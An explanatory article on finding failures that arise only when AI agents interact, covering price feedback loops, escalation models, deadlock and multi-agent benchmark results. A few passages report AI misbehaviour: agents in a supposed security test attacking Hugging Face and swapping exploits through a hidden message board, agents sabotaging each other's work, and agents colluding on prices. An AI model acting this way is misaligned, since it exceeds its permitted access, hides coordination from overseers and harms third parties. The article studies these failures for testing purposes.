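# Testing AI agents for failures that only appear when they interact

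## Why agents that behave well alone can fail together

An agent is software that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal someone gave it. Programs that set prices in online shops are agents, and so are assistants that write code or book appointments. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, which misses failures that arise only when several agents run together and react to one another. Prices can climb without limit, agents can undo one another's work, or all of them can wait and get nothing done. Some of the methods for finding such failures before release come from finance, advertising and online retail, where automated agents have interacted for years.

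### The $23.7 million textbook

In spring 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he watched the page for the next week or so and worked out what the sellers' software was doing.

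A seller called profnath reset its price once a day to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, which doubled it about every three days. On the second day Eisen saw the more expensive copy at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds would raise that to within fifty dollars of the actual peak, $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had looked at it, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

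Both rules make sense if the other seller's price stays fixed. Suppose it stays at $100. Profnath's program then sets its price at $99.83, which makes its new copy the cheapest by 17 cents. Bordeebook's program sets its price at $127.06, which makes sense if, as Eisen guessed, bordeebook did not own the book and would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. The markup would cover that cost, and bordeebook had far more customer ratings than profnath, so it could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a trusted seller. A tester who ran either program against a fixed price, at any level, would have found nothing wrong except perhaps the lack of an upper limit.

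Neither factor was faulty on its own, because the spiral depended on both. If profnath had undercut by 30 per cent, the product of the two factors would have been about 0.89, and prices would have fallen despite the same markup.

### What counts as an interaction failure

Most of the recent concern is about language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. They point out that chess engines and rule-based automation run in similar loops. But a tester can't reduce a language model's choices to a one-line rule, whereas a pricing program may follow one simple enough to work out from the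 listings, as Eisen did.

An interaction failure is a harmful outcome that occurs when agents run together but not when each runs alone under matched conditions. The conditions must match because agents running together can also fail for lack of resources. For example, if four agents share a computing budget and do poor work, the budget may simply have been too small, and an agent working alone on a quarter of it would have done just as badly. That would not be an interaction failure, because the presence of the other agents made no difference.

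The definition excludes harm that needs a malicious participant. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used its model Claude for an espionage campaign, splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to separate Claude agents. Many agents took part, but the harm began with the people directing them. The definition also excludes failures of a single faulty agent, such as one that would delete the wrong files even if no other agent were present. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system.

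Real incidents can involve both individual and group failures. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, supposedly taking a cybersecurity test, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and passed exploits to one another through a hidden message board. Some of them gave their peers' participation as a reason to carry on, so the group clearly mattered. But Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks an agent was unlikely to come across the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the group amplified a fault its members already had. Only running the same agents in isolation could show how much of the harm came from the group and how much from the individual agents.

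### Why safety does not add up

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". In an ordinary test, a tester gives the agent a task in surroundings that stay fixed or follow a script, so the result covers only the situations that arise there. When agents interact, what agent A does changes what agent B observes, and B's response changes what A observes next. After a few exchanges, A may be in a situation that no tester thought of and that A would never have reached by itself. This can happen even if both agents behave the way they did in their own tests.

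Two recent papers formalize this. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) call an agent safe in isolation if, whatever its input, it never sends its computer a request to run a program from some dangerous class. They then let agents send one another messages, which are added to the record of everything the recipient has seen. A message can therefore produce a record that the recipient's own inputs and tools would never have produced, and a proof about the agent alone may not cover what it does next. They show that a system made up only of agents that are safe in isolation can be unsafe. As they note, McCullough had already shown in computer security that connecting two systems judged secure can create an insecure one.

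*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a deliberately small example. One agent has capability A, another has capability B, and a forbidden capability C requires both. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot reach the internet, and another can send email but cannot open the records. Each is harmless alone, but together they can leak the records. This failure can occur with only three capabilities and one "and" condition, without an attacker. A map that links capabilities only in pairs cannot represent the problem, because neither A nor B leads to C on its own.

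These existence proofs rule out any general guarantee that components which pass separately will be safe together, but a developer can learn little from them about how two particular agents will behave together. To learn that, the developer has to look at agents doing actual work.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares failures of Claude Opus 4.8 when one agent did a whole programming job and when two agents worked on it in parallel. In 92% of the lone agent's failures, the code departed from what the tests required, for instance by putting logic in the wrong function. The parallel agents mostly failed at integration. In 58% of the cases where their changes contradicted each other, each agent's half passed its own tests, yet no combination of the halves passed the joint tests. Nearly all of those cases (98%) also produced a merge conflict,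 a warning from the version-control software that it cannot combine two sets of edits. That warning makes the failure easy to notice and therefore fairly benign, unlike a slow rise in prices, which triggers no such warning.

How a multi-agent system behaves depends a great deal on its individual agents, and the pattern of who passes output to whom clearly matters too. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, goes further than the evidence allows by holding that this pattern governs a system's behaviour, rather than the properties of its components. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen simulated a clinic in which each caller had a separate agent. They kept the arrangement of agents the same but changed the instructions that every agent received. With Claude Opus 5, this raised the share of urgent patients who were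 booked on time, with the displaced patient also rebooked, from 70.5% to 95.3%. Even so, nobody can tell which individual behaviour is good enough until the agents interact.

### The forms these failures take

The fly book is an example of runaway feedback, a loop in which each agent's reaction to the others amplifies the change it is reacting to. Each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance by a factor called the loop gain, which determines whether the disturbance grows or dies out.

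Escalation is a related failure in which each agent answers another's move with a more forceful one. For example, Claude agents with conflicting instructions for the same program began sabotaging one another's work. In a deadlock, every agent waits for something another agent holds, so none can proceed. If two coding agents each lock a file the other needs, both will wait until something outside intervenes.

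Agents can overload a shared system even when each agent's demands are reasonable on their own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests. Agents built on the same model make overload worse because they tend to try the same solution at the same time.

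In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between them. Unlike the other failures, it arises because the agents coordinate too well. When Anthropic removed every private channel between agents in a pricing game, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures differently, by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In their example, two models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle, one trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but the pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

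Their second category, conflict, covers agents whose goals differ but overlap. They use the word broadly, for any outcome where another possible outcome would have been better for someone and worse for nobody. War and the emptying of a shared fishery both count. The last category, collusion, is cooperation between agents that should be competing, usually at the expense of a third party such as the customer.

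Hammond and colleagues expect greater capability to affect these categories differently. Agents that communicate better and reason better about others should miscoordinate less. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals themselves are at odds with the outcome people want. A developer who sees coordination improve with each new model therefore can't assume that conflict and collusion are becoming less of a problem.

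Runaway feedback does not fit neatly into any of the three. Hammond and colleagues mention the Amazon book in a footnote to their passage on collusion in markets, but it seems out of place there, because the two programs were not cooperating in any useful sense and reached a price that nobody would pay. The example fits better in their discussion of feedback loops, which refers back to the same footnote. They place feedback loops under "destabilising dynamics", one of seven risk factors that can lead to failures largely regardless of the agents' exact goals.

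A group of agents can become unstable when its members adapt to one another. The group can be modeled as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how quantities change over time. If the agents are fixed, their actions and the state of their surroundings change. If they learn, their strategies change too. The system may settle down, but it may also keep escalating, repeat in cycles, or become chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different outcome. It can also shift abruptly into a new pattern after a small outside change, such as the arrival of one more agent.

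A single agent that uses Q-learning, a standard method by which software learns from reward, is guaranteed to settle on the best strategy under modest conditions. When several such agents with partly conflicting interests learn together, their strategies can cycle forever. A group that looks healthy after an hour of testing may therefore not have settled, and its behavior along the way matters as well as where it ends up.

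### Where agents now meet

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for their 2026 study and found that organisations rarely designed agents to coordinate. But agents still interact when assistants working for different employees share documents, calendars and codebases. Because nobody set out to build a group of agents, testing how they behave together may not be anyone's job. Markets have had this problem for longer, as in the case of the fly book.

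Agents have more recently begun to interact through group orders, and the delivery company DoorDash already lets several people's agents add to one cart. Paliskara and colleagues simulated similar situations, with personal assistants sharing a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip. One person in each group had a particular request, such as wanting only a side dish. A single agent serving everyone honoured the request about twice as often as a team of separate assistants that could message one another. In 94–99% of completed team runs, the request was sent in time to the assistant that placed the order. But that assistant had the request in view when it placed the order in only 47–67% of runs, because an agent could check out before a waiting message reached it.

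Developers have been slow to publish tests of how agents interact. Hammond and colleagues complained in early 2025 that companies build and test AI systems in isolation. Eighteen months later, Anderson searched for multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. The search found only Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending businesses, and some basic evaluations in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

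## Predicting failures from the design of the system

A developer can find some interaction failures from the design, before running any agents, by writing down which agents can affect which others, looking for loops, and working out whether a disturbance that enters a loop will grow or die away. This takes little effort, and any loop that looks dangerous is an obvious candidate for the first tests.

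### Mapping who affects whom

The work starts with a list of the agents. For each one, the developer notes what it observes, what it can change, what it shares with the others and what its instructions tell it to do. Suppose a company runs its website with three agents:

| Agent | Observes | Can change | Shares | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling agent | Page speed, past cuts to its requests | How many servers it requests | Spare servers, deployment lock | Keep pages fast |
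| Cost agent | Spending, requests for servers | How much of each request it cuts | Budget | Keep spending under a target |
| Repair agent | Faulty servers | Which servers are online | Spare servers, deployment lock | Replace faulty servers quickly |

The deployment lock is a marker that lets only one agent at a time change the running website. The "can change" column should list everything each agent has permission to change, because an agent may use any tool it has. If the repair agent can edit the budget file, the map should show that agent as an influence on the budget, even if nobody expects it to edit that file.

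Compiling the list can be difficult. Reid and colleagues describe how business departments automate separately although their work is connected. For example, a human-resources agent that processes a new hire has to coordinate with IT agents that grant access and finance agents that set up payroll. Each department can describe its own agent, but someone has to collect and compare the descriptions.

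Conflicting instructions are fairly easy to spot once they are side by side. When traffic is heavy, no number of servers will satisfy the instructions of both the scaling agent and the cost agent, so each will have a reason to undo the other's changes.

The developer then draws the list as a graph, with a dot for each agent and each shared quantity. Arrows run from each agent to each quantity it changes, and from each quantity to every agent that observes it. A loop that passes through two or more agents deserves attention, because testing one agent alone leaves out part of the loop. In the example, the scaling agent may respond to a cut by padding its next request, and the cost agent may respond to the padded request by cutting deeper.

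Testers can mark each arrow with a plus if more of one thing leads to more of the next, and with a minus if it leads to less. A loop with an even number of minus signs, including zero, reinforces a disturbance. Padding and cuts form a loop like this. A loop with an odd number counteracts the disturbance, as a thermostat does, but it can still go wrong if the correction is too strong.

### Loop gain and too many correctors

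The gain of a loop is the factor by which each trip around it multiplies a disturbance. The developer can estimate the gain of a single loop by multiplying the responses around it. Suppose the scaling agent pads its next request by 0.8 servers for every server it lost, and the cost agent cuts 1.5 servers for every server of padding. The gain is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. An accidental cut of 10 servers leads to a cut of 12 after one trip, 14.4 after two, and about 62 after ten. If the cost agent cut only 1.1 servers for every server of padding, the gain would be 0.88, and the cut would shrink to less than 3 servers after ten trips.

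After n trips, the disturbance is its original size times the gain to the power n, so it grows if the gain is above 1 and shrinks if the gain is below 1. A gain just below 1 can still be a problem if the original disturbance persists, because every trip adds a smaller one to it, and the total approaches 1/(1 − gain) times the original. With a gain of 0.9, a lasting disturbance of 10 servers grows to 100.

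Speed also matters because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, automated traders act much faster than the people overseeing them, which makes it harder to step in when a loop goes wrong. A gain of 1.268, as in the Amazon sellers' loop, turns $35 into more than $23 million in 57 trips around the loop. That takes about eight weeks at one trip a day, but less than a minute at one trip a second.

Overcorrection can occur when several agents try to fix the same problem. Suppose N scaling agents all watch one shortage of servers. In every round, each of them corrects a fraction g of the shortage and makes no allowance for the others. Together they correct Ng of it, so

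new error = (1 − Ng) × old error.

Let g be 0.5. One agent halves the error each round, so a shortage of 100 servers becomes 50, then 25. Two agents remove the shortage in one round. Three overshoot, leaving a surplus of 50, then a shortage of 25, and so on until the error disappears. Four agents alternate forever between a shortage of 100 and a surplus of 100. Five turn the shortage into a surplus of 150, then a shortage of 225, and the swings keep growing.

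The error dies out only if Ng is between 0 and 2. An agent with g = 0.5 looks sensible when tested alone and perfect when tested with two copies. With five copies, Ng is 2.5, so the error doesn't die out, but a developer who ran only the first two tests would see no sign of this.

The problem arises because the agents act at the same time on the same reading. If the five agents took turns and each checked the current shortage before acting, they would reduce it from 100 to 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and finally about 3. So the map should record when each agent reads a shared quantity as well as whether it does. The developer could also give the job to one agent, or divide each agent's correction by N, as long as someone keeps N up to date.

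Delay makes overcorrection worse. Suppose new servers take a while to show up in the figures, so that the agents respond to the error of the round before:

new error = old error − Ng × error one round earlier.

Two agents with g = 0.5 removed the error at once when their information was fresh, but with delayed information they make it swing forever. A shortage of 100 stays at 100 for a round because neither agent has seen it yet. It then falls to 0, becomes a surplus of 100 for two rounds, returns to 0 and starts again. With three agents, the swings grow.

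The error dies out only if Ng stays below 2 with no delay, below 1 with one round of delay, below about 0.62 with two rounds and below about 0.45 with three. With three rounds of delay, even a single agent with g = 0.5 is unstable, and a solo test would catch this if it included the delay. Developers often leave delays out of a test environment to save time, which would hide the fault.

These calculations assume that each agent's correction stays proportional to the error, but real systems have limits. A company with 300 servers can't have a surplus of 1,000, so growing swings would reach the limits and then swing back and forth between them. The calculation can predict whether a small disturbance will grow, but not how large it will eventually get.

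### Escalation and Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, devised the best-known model of escalation to describe arms races. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews how later researchers have used it. The model consists of two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + c

dy/dt = lx − by + d

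Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each side responds to the other's arms. The restraint terms a and b measure how much the cost and fatigue of each side's own arms slow its buildup. The constants c and d stand for grievances that don't depend on the current level of arms. For software agents, x and y could measure how forceful each agent's moves are, from a polite request to revoking the other's access.

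The two sides settle at a stable level if the product of the restraint terms exceeds the product of the reaction terms, ab > kl. If ab < kl, any departure from the balance point grows, unless it lies exactly along one special direction. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive this by measuring x and y from the balance point and eliminating one of them, which leaves a quadratic equation for the rate λ at which a departure grows, λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both solutions are negative if ab > kl, and one is positive if ab < kl.

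In this example, two agents have a = b = 1 and c = d = 10, with time measured in days. Agent A reacts mildly (k = 0.4) and agent B reacts strongly (l = 2). The product of the reaction terms is 0.8, less than 1, so the pair is stable. It settles at x = 70 and y = 150, and in the long run a disturbance halves about every six and a half days.

If A's reaction rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the product becomes 1.2 and a disturbance eventually doubles about every week. B is the same agent in both cases, so no test of B alone could reveal the difference. A still reacts much less strongly than B, and a reviewer who looked only for aggressive agents would probably have worried about B.

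Richardson's condition is the same as the loop-gain rule. If B's arms stay constant, each unit of them eventually adds k/a to A's level. In the same way, each unit of A's arms adds l/b to B's level. The gain round the loop is therefore kl/(ab), which is 0.8 in the stable case and 1.2 in the unstable one.

Agents with friendly instructions can still escalate. Setting c and d to −10 in the unstable pair makes both agents inclined to calm down. The balance point is now x = 80, y = 150, and it acts as a tipping point. Hostility fades away if both agents start well below it, but grows without limit if both start above it. A developer who starts every test from a calm state would therefore miss the escalation.

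What each agent reacts to also matters. Richardson considered a version in which each side responds only to the gap between the other's arms and its own. An agent's own level then restrains it in two ways, through fatigue and by closing the gap, so the restraint product always exceeds the reaction product. Two agents that each try only to catch up with the other therefore can't escalate without limit, but they can if each aims to stay 20 per cent ahead and fatigue is weak enough. The difference between these aims may be only a few words in an instruction, so it is worth looking for.

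Checking agents in pairs isn't enough. As Smith notes, three countries can be unstable together even when every pair is stable. Suppose each of three agents has a restraint of 1 and reacts to each of the others with strength 0.6. For any two agents alone, the product of the two reaction strengths is 0.36, which is below 1, so the pair is stable. With all three, each agent's combined reaction to the other two is 1.2, which exceeds its restraint of 1, so all three escalate.

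Delay can also destabilize a stable pair here. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, calculate the longest delay at which a stable pair remains stable if both reaction and restraint depend on old information. For the stable pair above, their formula gives about 0.83 days. With a longer delay, the levels swing by growing amounts. They also found that an earlier analysis had put the limit three times too high.

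Richardson's test of the model gives developers only weak evidence for trusting it. He used the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from a total of £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase against the total, four points fell close to a straight line, as the model predicts. But all four points come from one arms race, and the same growth could have come from pressures inside each country, with no reaction to the other side.

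Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations of this kind in data on military spending. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but stopped fitting at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Richardson himself called this way of treating large groups a caricature in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), and elsewhere he wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

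The model is most useful to developers for identifying which changes make escalation more likely. It shows that a small increase in one agent's reaction can push a pair into escalation, that the starting level matters, and that a third agent can destabilise two that were stable together. The values of k and l have to come from outside the model.

### Deadlock and livelock

In a deadlock nothing grows, because the agents have stopped. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, list four conditions that must all hold for this to happen:

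- **Mutual exclusion:** only one agent at a time can use a resource.
- **Hold and wait:** agents keep what they have while they wait for more.
- **No preemption:** nobody can take a resource from an agent until it has finished.
- **Circular wait:** there is a ring of agents in which each holds something the next one is requesting.

In the website example, the repair agent might take the deployment lock and then ask for the last spare server. If the scaling agent has already reserved that server and is asking for the lock, neither can continue. Coffman and colleagues also count programs and data as resources, so agents can block each other in the same way over a file or a database record.

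A wait-for graph shows the ring, with a dot for each agent and an arrow from each agent to the one it is waiting for. When there is only one of each resource and the first three conditions hold, there is a deadlock if and only if the graph has a cycle.

When a resource has several interchangeable copies, a cycle no longer proves a deadlock. Suppose there are two spare servers, one held by the scaling agent and the other by a backup agent that is about to finish. The repair agent and the scaling agent still form a cycle, but once the backup agent releases its server, the repair agent can take it, finish, and give up the lock.

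Coffman and colleagues describe a method that handles such cases. It finds an agent whose outstanding requests could be met with the free resources, treats that agent as finished, frees everything it holds, and repeats until no such agent remains. Any agents left over are deadlocked.

A developer can apply the same idea before anything runs, by drawing an arrow from one resource to another wherever an agent might hold the first while requesting the second. If this graph has no cycle, the agents cannot deadlock over the resources in it. If it has one, a deadlock is possible but may be rare, because it depends on timing. The website agents get stuck only if each takes its first resource before the other has finished. That might happen once in a thousand runs, so checking the graph can be a more reliable way to find this failure than running a batch of tests. Developers still have to measure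 how often it happens in practice.

Removing any one of the four conditions prevents deadlock. Agents can request everything they need at once, though some of it may then sit idle for a long time. They can release what they hold whenever the system refuses a further request, which is practical only if they can resume their work later. Or they can take resources in a fixed order, such as always the lock before a server, so that they can't form a ring in which each waits for the next. The software that hands out the resources should enforce the rule. Stating it in a prompt is much less reliable, since a language-model agent may not follow it every time.

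In a livelock, by contrast, the agents keep acting, but their actions prevent one another from making progress. Zave (1999) gives an example from telephony in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*. A service called Call ASAP waits until two phones are free, rings the subscriber, rings the other person and connects them. If any step fails, it tries again shortly afterwards.

Suppose Alice and Bob both use Call ASAP to reach each other. When both phones become free, the two copies of the service act at about the same time. Neither can reach both people, so each gives up and sets a timer. They try again at the same time and fail again, although both phones are idle between attempts.

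A wait-for graph may not reveal this, because neither copy waits forever. The warning signs in a design are automatic retries and agents that retry in the same way at the same time. Random waiting times before each retry would usually break the pattern. A conversation between language-model agents that keeps repeating itself is a similar failure. The message log would show plenty of activity, so only a count of finished tasks would reveal the problem.

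### What telephone engineers achieved

Call ASAP is an example of a broader problem that telephone companies faced long before language-model agents existed. From the 1960s, computer-controlled switches let them add features such as call forwarding to the basic service. Turner and Magill (2013) explain in *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems* that features that teams design and test independently may not work together. If a subscriber has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy, the two conflict whenever a call arrives while that person is on the phone. Call waiting should signal the new call, while call forwarding should send it elsewhere.

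Engineers named this the feature-interaction problem. *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (du Bousquet, 1999) gives a formal definition close to that of an interaction failure between agents: each feature meets its own requirements when it is the only addition to the basic service, but at least one requirement is not met when the features are combined. Zave stresses that some interactions are useful and that people can disagree about which, so a detection tool needs a statement of what should happen.

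One approach was to describe each feature as a set of states with rules for moving between them, combine the descriptions, and have a computer search every situation the combination could reach. In *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, Au and Atlee (1997) tried this on a published list of 23 known interactions. Their tools detected 11, and they hoped to detect 15 after a further check.

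The method detected interactions such as a forwarding loop, in which A forwards calls to B and B forwards them back to A. Of the eight interactions it missed, seven involved features or services that its notation could not describe. The eighth was a race in which two people's automatic callback features dial each other at the same moment, find both lines busy and try again. The method missed this one because the descriptions left out how long things take.

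Combining features also quickly increased the number of situations to search. Three-way calling alone produced about 200 transitions between states, call waiting alone produced about 1,000, and the two together produced more than 5,000. The search grew especially large when the features had little to do with each other, because their steps could occur in almost any order.

*Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) describes a 1998 contest to compare detection tools. Six teams had five months to analyse ten features and then about two weeks for two more. Du Bousquet and colleagues won with a tool that ran models of the features, generated random but realistic actions by callers, and checked whether any requirement failed. It tried 78 combinations of one or two features, with about a million test cases each.

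The winning tool reported 83 interactions. The organisers did not accept 14 of them, and the tool missed 19 that they considered genuine. Du Bousquet attributes the misses to the requirements the team wrote. For most features, hanging up ends the call, but with call waiting it may not. The informal descriptions left the meaning of "ending a call" implicit, so the team never wrote a requirement about it. Without that requirement, the tool could not detect violations even with a million test cases.

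Du Bousquet also tried a model checker, a program that attempts to prove that a system meets a requirement by checking every reachable state. Random testing had found 12 interactions in 12 pairs of features. The model checker found six of these but missed the other six, which involved four pairs that were too large for it to handle. When it finished, it could prove that no violation existed, which random testing cannot do.

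These results probably overstate how well desk analysis would work for AI agents. Telephone features had written specifications and a limited set of possible events, yet good tools still missed a substantial share of the clashes. It seems sensible to write down every unstated assumption about what "finished", "busy" or "approved" means before testing begins, and to treat each one as a possible clash.

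### Where reactions have to be measured

A language-model agent has no fixed reaction rule, so its reply to a forceful move may depend on the move's wording, the contents of the agent's memory and the model version. The reply may also differ between two runs from the same starting state. The map can therefore show that A and B form a loop, but not whether the gain is 0.8 or 1.2.

The developer can estimate the gain by testing one agent at a time against a scripted partner. The partner makes a mild move in some runs and a stronger one in others, and the developer scores how forceful the agent's reply is. The agent's response is the increase in the force of its reply for each unit increase in the strength of the move. The developer then does the same for the other agent and multiplies the two responses to get the gain.

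The answer will often be uncertain. Suppose A's measured response is 0.7, give or take 0.1, and B's is 1.3, give or take 0.1. The best estimate of the gain, which is the product of the two, is 0.91, which suggests that disturbances die out. But the gain could be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12, so the loop may well be unstable. The developer should treat it as dangerous until more runs narrow the range.

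When the gain varies from round to round, a disturbance can tend to shrink even if the average gain is above 1. Suppose the gain is 1.6 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The average is 1.05, but one round at each value multiplies a disturbance by 0.8, so it tends to shrink over a long run. Five high rounds in a row would still enlarge it about tenfold, and that happens about once in 32 sequences of five. The developer should therefore look at the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

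Even a careful measurement covers only the scripted moves, so estimates made before the agents run together can guide joint tests but can't replace them. For each failure, the table lists the precondition to look for in the design and the quantity to log once the agents run.

| Failure | Precondition | Quantity to log |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway feedback | A reinforcing loop through two or more agents, with a gain above 1 | Size of each change compared with the change one trip earlier |
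| Overcorrection | Several agents correct the same error at once, with Ng above 2, or above a lower limit if there is delay | Size and direction of the error, and the age of the reading each agent used |
| Escalation | Conflicting instructions, and reaction terms whose product exceeds that of the restraint terms | Force of each move and of the reply to it, on a fixed scale |
| Deadlock | All four of Coffman's conditions | Which agent holds each resource, which agents are waiting for it, and for how long |
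| Livelock | Agents that retry in the same way at about the same time | Tasks finished compared with actions taken |

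## Showing that the interaction causes the failure

A group of agents can fail because its members react badly to one another or because they are not good enough at the work. A developer can tell these causes apart by giving the same work to different arrangements of agents and comparing the results. After a joint run fails, the developer can also repeat it with recordings in place of some agents to find out whether the failure happens only with live partners.

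### Four arrangements and what they separate

Suppose four researchers share a computing budget overnight, and each has an agent to manage their own jobs. In a solo control, one agent runs alone, managing its own researcher's jobs with its usual share of the budget. In a coordinator baseline, a single agent manages all four researchers' jobs. In a silent team, the four agents run together but can't send messages, and in a talking team they can.

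| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Solo control and talking team | The presence of other agents changes how well an agent does its own task | The agent had more of a shared resource when it ran alone |
| Coordinator and talking team | Dividing the work among agents changes the outcome | The coordinator sees every request, controls every job and needs no messages, and any one of these could matter |
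| Silent team and talking team | Messages help or hurt | Messages use up turns, and silent agents may still pass information through shared files |

If the coordinator fails as well, the task may be too hard for the model however the developer divides it.

The coordinator comparison is often the most useful, but it changes several things at once. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) added a control that separates two of them. The study tested 32 models on small mazes under three conditions. In the first, one agent saw the whole map. In the second, one agent received two copies of the map, each with about half the squares hidden, and had to combine them. In the third, two agents running the same model received one partial map each and had to agree on every move.

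About a third of the models did significantly worse when a single agent had to combine the two partial maps, and almost all of the models did worse when they had to work with a partner. The single agent had the same information, split the same way, so the split can't account for the further drop.

In one conversation between two Grok 3 agents, the first gave positions as row then column, while the second read them as column then row. The mismatch was not apparent at the outset because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order.

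### When each person has a separate agent

Paliskara and colleagues compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios across four environments, with each agent in a team serving a different person. They tested up to five models in each environment: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max from Alibaba. They usually ran 20 episodes for each combination of model, scenario and arrangement. They are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

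In the first environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. In one scenario, 92 jobs needed a total of 288 million tokens, but the budget was only 100 million. One researcher's results were for an executive review on Monday, while another said Friday would be fine. Every job started automatically, so if no agent cancelled anything, much of the budget would go to jobs that never finished.

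The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best achievable total. With Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, the talking team 30% and the silent team 7%. With Sonnet 5, they scored 32%, 12% and 2%. Messages therefore closed only about 40% of the gap between the silent team and the coordinator with Opus 5, and a third with Sonnet 5.

Agents were also more likely to be idle in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took at least one action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Lower participation, later starts and especially spending on unfinished jobs were associated with lower scores, but may not have caused them, because the larger teams also had different scenarios.

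Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised scores at every team size. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. But every lead was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone, so some of the lead's advantage may come from better instructions. The exact scores are also somewhat uncertain because technical errors by the model provider removed about a fifth of Opus 5's talking-team episodes, including every episode of three scenarios.

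A lead with no guidance made things worse in the second environment, where four agents each had to get a code change into a release before a deadline, with too little capacity to test all four. Talking teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. In the hardest scenario, adding an unguided lead cut Opus 5's score from 65% to 38%. When the lead and the agents all knew which changes mattered most, and the lead dropped the least important one at the start, teams averaged 97% with both models, though over only five episodes per scenario.

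### Where silence worked better

The third environment was the clinic described earlier, where success meant booking the urgent patient in time and rebooking anyone displaced. Every slot was full when the urgent calls began. In half the scenarios, the patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. In the other half, the facts were spread over two to five calls, so different agents could hold different facts. The table gives success rates for coordinators and talking teams.

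| Model | Scattered facts, coordinator | Scattered facts, team | Facts in one call, coordinator | Facts in one call, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 92.1% | 82.5% |

For GPT-5.6-sol, the gap between coordinator and team was 36 points when the facts were scattered and 4 points when they were provided together, so splitting the information seems to explain most of the gap. For Opus 5, the gap was 14 points with scattered facts and 12 with the facts together, so most of it must have another cause.

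The records suggest that agents often failed to act on facts they had. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed a patient with scattered facts, one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the episode. In 57%, the agent that last acted for the patient already had them all. These agents often booked the patient on a later day without moving the routine appointments.

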